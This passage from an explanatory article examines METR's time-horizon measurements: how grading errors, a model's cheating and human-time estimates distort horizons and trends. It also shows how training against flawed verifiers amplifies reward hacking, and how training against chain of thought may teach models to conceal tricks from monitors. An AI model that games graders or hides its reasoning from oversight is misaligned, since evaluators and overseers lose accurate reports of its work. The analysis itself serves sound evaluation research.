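| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If the task must be solved by permitted means, counting runs in which the model cheated as successes would make each one a false pass. Counting them as failures is right for a client, who has no use for an answer obtained by cheating, but it may understate what the model can do, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

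METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats. Rerunning the affected tasks with a clearer ban on cheating might therefore have been more informative than choosing among the three treatments, as long as reviewers still caught the remaining cheating.

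The problem was worse because none of the tasks METR used then took a person more than 30 hours, and METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. When a model passes nearly all the long tasks, its horizon depends on the few it fails, and changing the verdict on any of those can move the horizon a long way. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. METR considers those successes legitimate, but a handful of false passes would have moved the horizon just as far.

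### Repairing the tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks to the set and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also updated 53 existing tasks, changing the definition of 40 of them. It says the tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors.

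The 15 removed and 40 redefined tasks make up about a third of the original set. This suggests that even carefully built tasks need repeated checking, especially once stronger models start finding ways around them. A third of the old verdicts were not necessarily wrong, though, because a task with a confusing description can still produce correct verdicts.

The revision changed some time horizons a lot. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the estimate became more precise, with the upper end of its confidence interval falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It doesn't separate the effect of correcting faulty tasks, so we can't tell from these figures how large the grading errors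 were.

The human times were another source of uncertainty, one that even perfect grading would not remove. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. According to its later analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this could shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

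### Why there is no 99% horizon

A client who wants to hand over work without checking it would like to know the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. METR says it can't measure this without about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole set contains, and a grading error rate far below 1%.

The number of tasks has to be so large because a model that fails 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). With only 31 tasks, it would have a 73% chance of passing them all, and many less reliable models could also pass. The tasks also need to be diverse, because 300 versions of the same task could all miss the kind of work that makes the model fail.

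The limit on wrong verdicts follows from the pass-rate formula. If the grader rejects 2% of good work at every length, even a perfect model has a pass rate of 98%. No model can then reach 99% on tasks of any length, so every model's 99% horizon is measured as zero. OpenAI found flaws in about 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which is far too many for measuring a 99% horizon.

The same fault distorts the 50% horizon much less. With a false rejection rate of 2% and no false passes, the observed pass rate is 50% where the true rate is 51%. This shifts the horizon by far less than METR's usual margin of error, which is a factor of about two in each direction. Evaluators can therefore measure a 50% horizon with imperfect graders, but to measure a horizon at the reliability many clients need, they would have to find and fix nearly every faulty task.

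### How much of this affects the trend

METR's original data, for models released from 2019 to 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. Growth has been faster in recent years, with doubling times on the revised tasks of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities in the update's title as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

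Grading errors don't affect the doubling time if they inflate every model's horizon by the same factor. If false passes make every horizon look two and a half times as long, the whole line on METR's chart moves up, but its slope stays the same. The slope changes only if that factor grows or shrinks over time. For example, if true horizons double every 131 days, and over two years false passes go from not inflating them at all to making them look 2.6 times as long, the measured doubling time would be about 105 days.

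Grading errors may have grown, because newer models attempt longer tasks, where bad work is harder to spot, and at least one of them cheated more than its predecessors. METR has several people review suspicious runs, which works against this, and counting cheating as failure may make recent progress look slower than it is. But the distortion could be large, since the time horizon estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about 4.6 doublings, or some 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

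Independent checks support the trend more strongly than they support any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. Accounting for their uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

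In an October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian looked at the shape of the curve instead. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used flexible curves, whose shape depends on the data, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard. To compare the methods, they hid some families of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden results. The flexible curves did better on all 12 measures. They mainly changed the 2-to-15-minute horizons of older models, moving some outside METR's original confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth in horizons.

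Both checks took METR's passes and failures as given, so neither tested whether those verdicts were correct. If false passes were more common on longer tasks, those tasks would look easier for AI than they are, and the flexible curve would flatten. The curve would also flatten if the longer tasks really were no harder. Only someone who reviewed the work could tell which explanation was right.

Extending the trend into the future is riskier than measuring it. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks over 30 hours in their data, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable statistical models to the revised data. The models matched past results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

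### Training against a faulty verifier

So far we have assumed that the grader's error rates are constant. But when developers use the grader's verdicts as a reward, training changes the work being graded and makes the remaining bad work more likely to pass.

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. In 40 attempts it does the work correctly, in 10 it uses a trick that fools the verifier, and in 50 it makes mistakes that the verifier catches. The verifier passes the 40 correct attempts and the 10 that use the trick, so training makes both behaviours more common. In the extreme case, the caught mistakes disappear and the other two behaviours stay in the same proportion, so the model does the work correctly 80% of the time and uses the trick 20% of the time.

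True success has doubled, so the training was worthwhile. But the verifier used to pass 10 of 60 bad attempts, or 17%, and now passes every bad attempt. The verifier hasn't changed, but training has removed the mistakes it could detect, so only those it can't detect remain.

The result is much worse on a harder task. If the model starts with 2 correct attempts, 10 tricks and 88 mistakes that the verifier catches, the same process leaves it with 17% correct work and 83% tricks, while the pass rate rises from 12% to 100%. Real training is more gradual and covers many tasks at once, but it moves in the same direction, because when correct attempts are rare, most of the reward goes to incorrect work that the verifier accepts.

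*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* documents a 2026 case in a medical model. Training raised the model's score on the rubric used as its reward, but its score for getting the patient's main decision right fell by more than half. The reward was a score rather than a pass or fail, but the rubric had the same weakness as the verifier in the example.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks like something such training could produce, but METR doesn't say that training caused it. METR points out that developers can train models on any task that can be graded automatically. A benchmark graded by programs is therefore likely to resemble the tasks models have practised on, including tasks with the same gaps in their checks.

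Adding a second verifier to catch the tricks can recreate the problem if developers also train against its verdicts. This is one reason METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions a trick may learn to use the trick without mentioning it. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

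Training also makes earlier measurements of the grader out of date. In the harder example, an evaluator who measured the verifier before training would have found that it passed 10 of 98 bad attempts, or about 10%, and never rejected good work. If she used those rates to correct the trained model's pass rate of 100%, she would get (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 100%, although the model does the work correctly only 17% of the time. She needs experts to review the trained model's work to correct its score.
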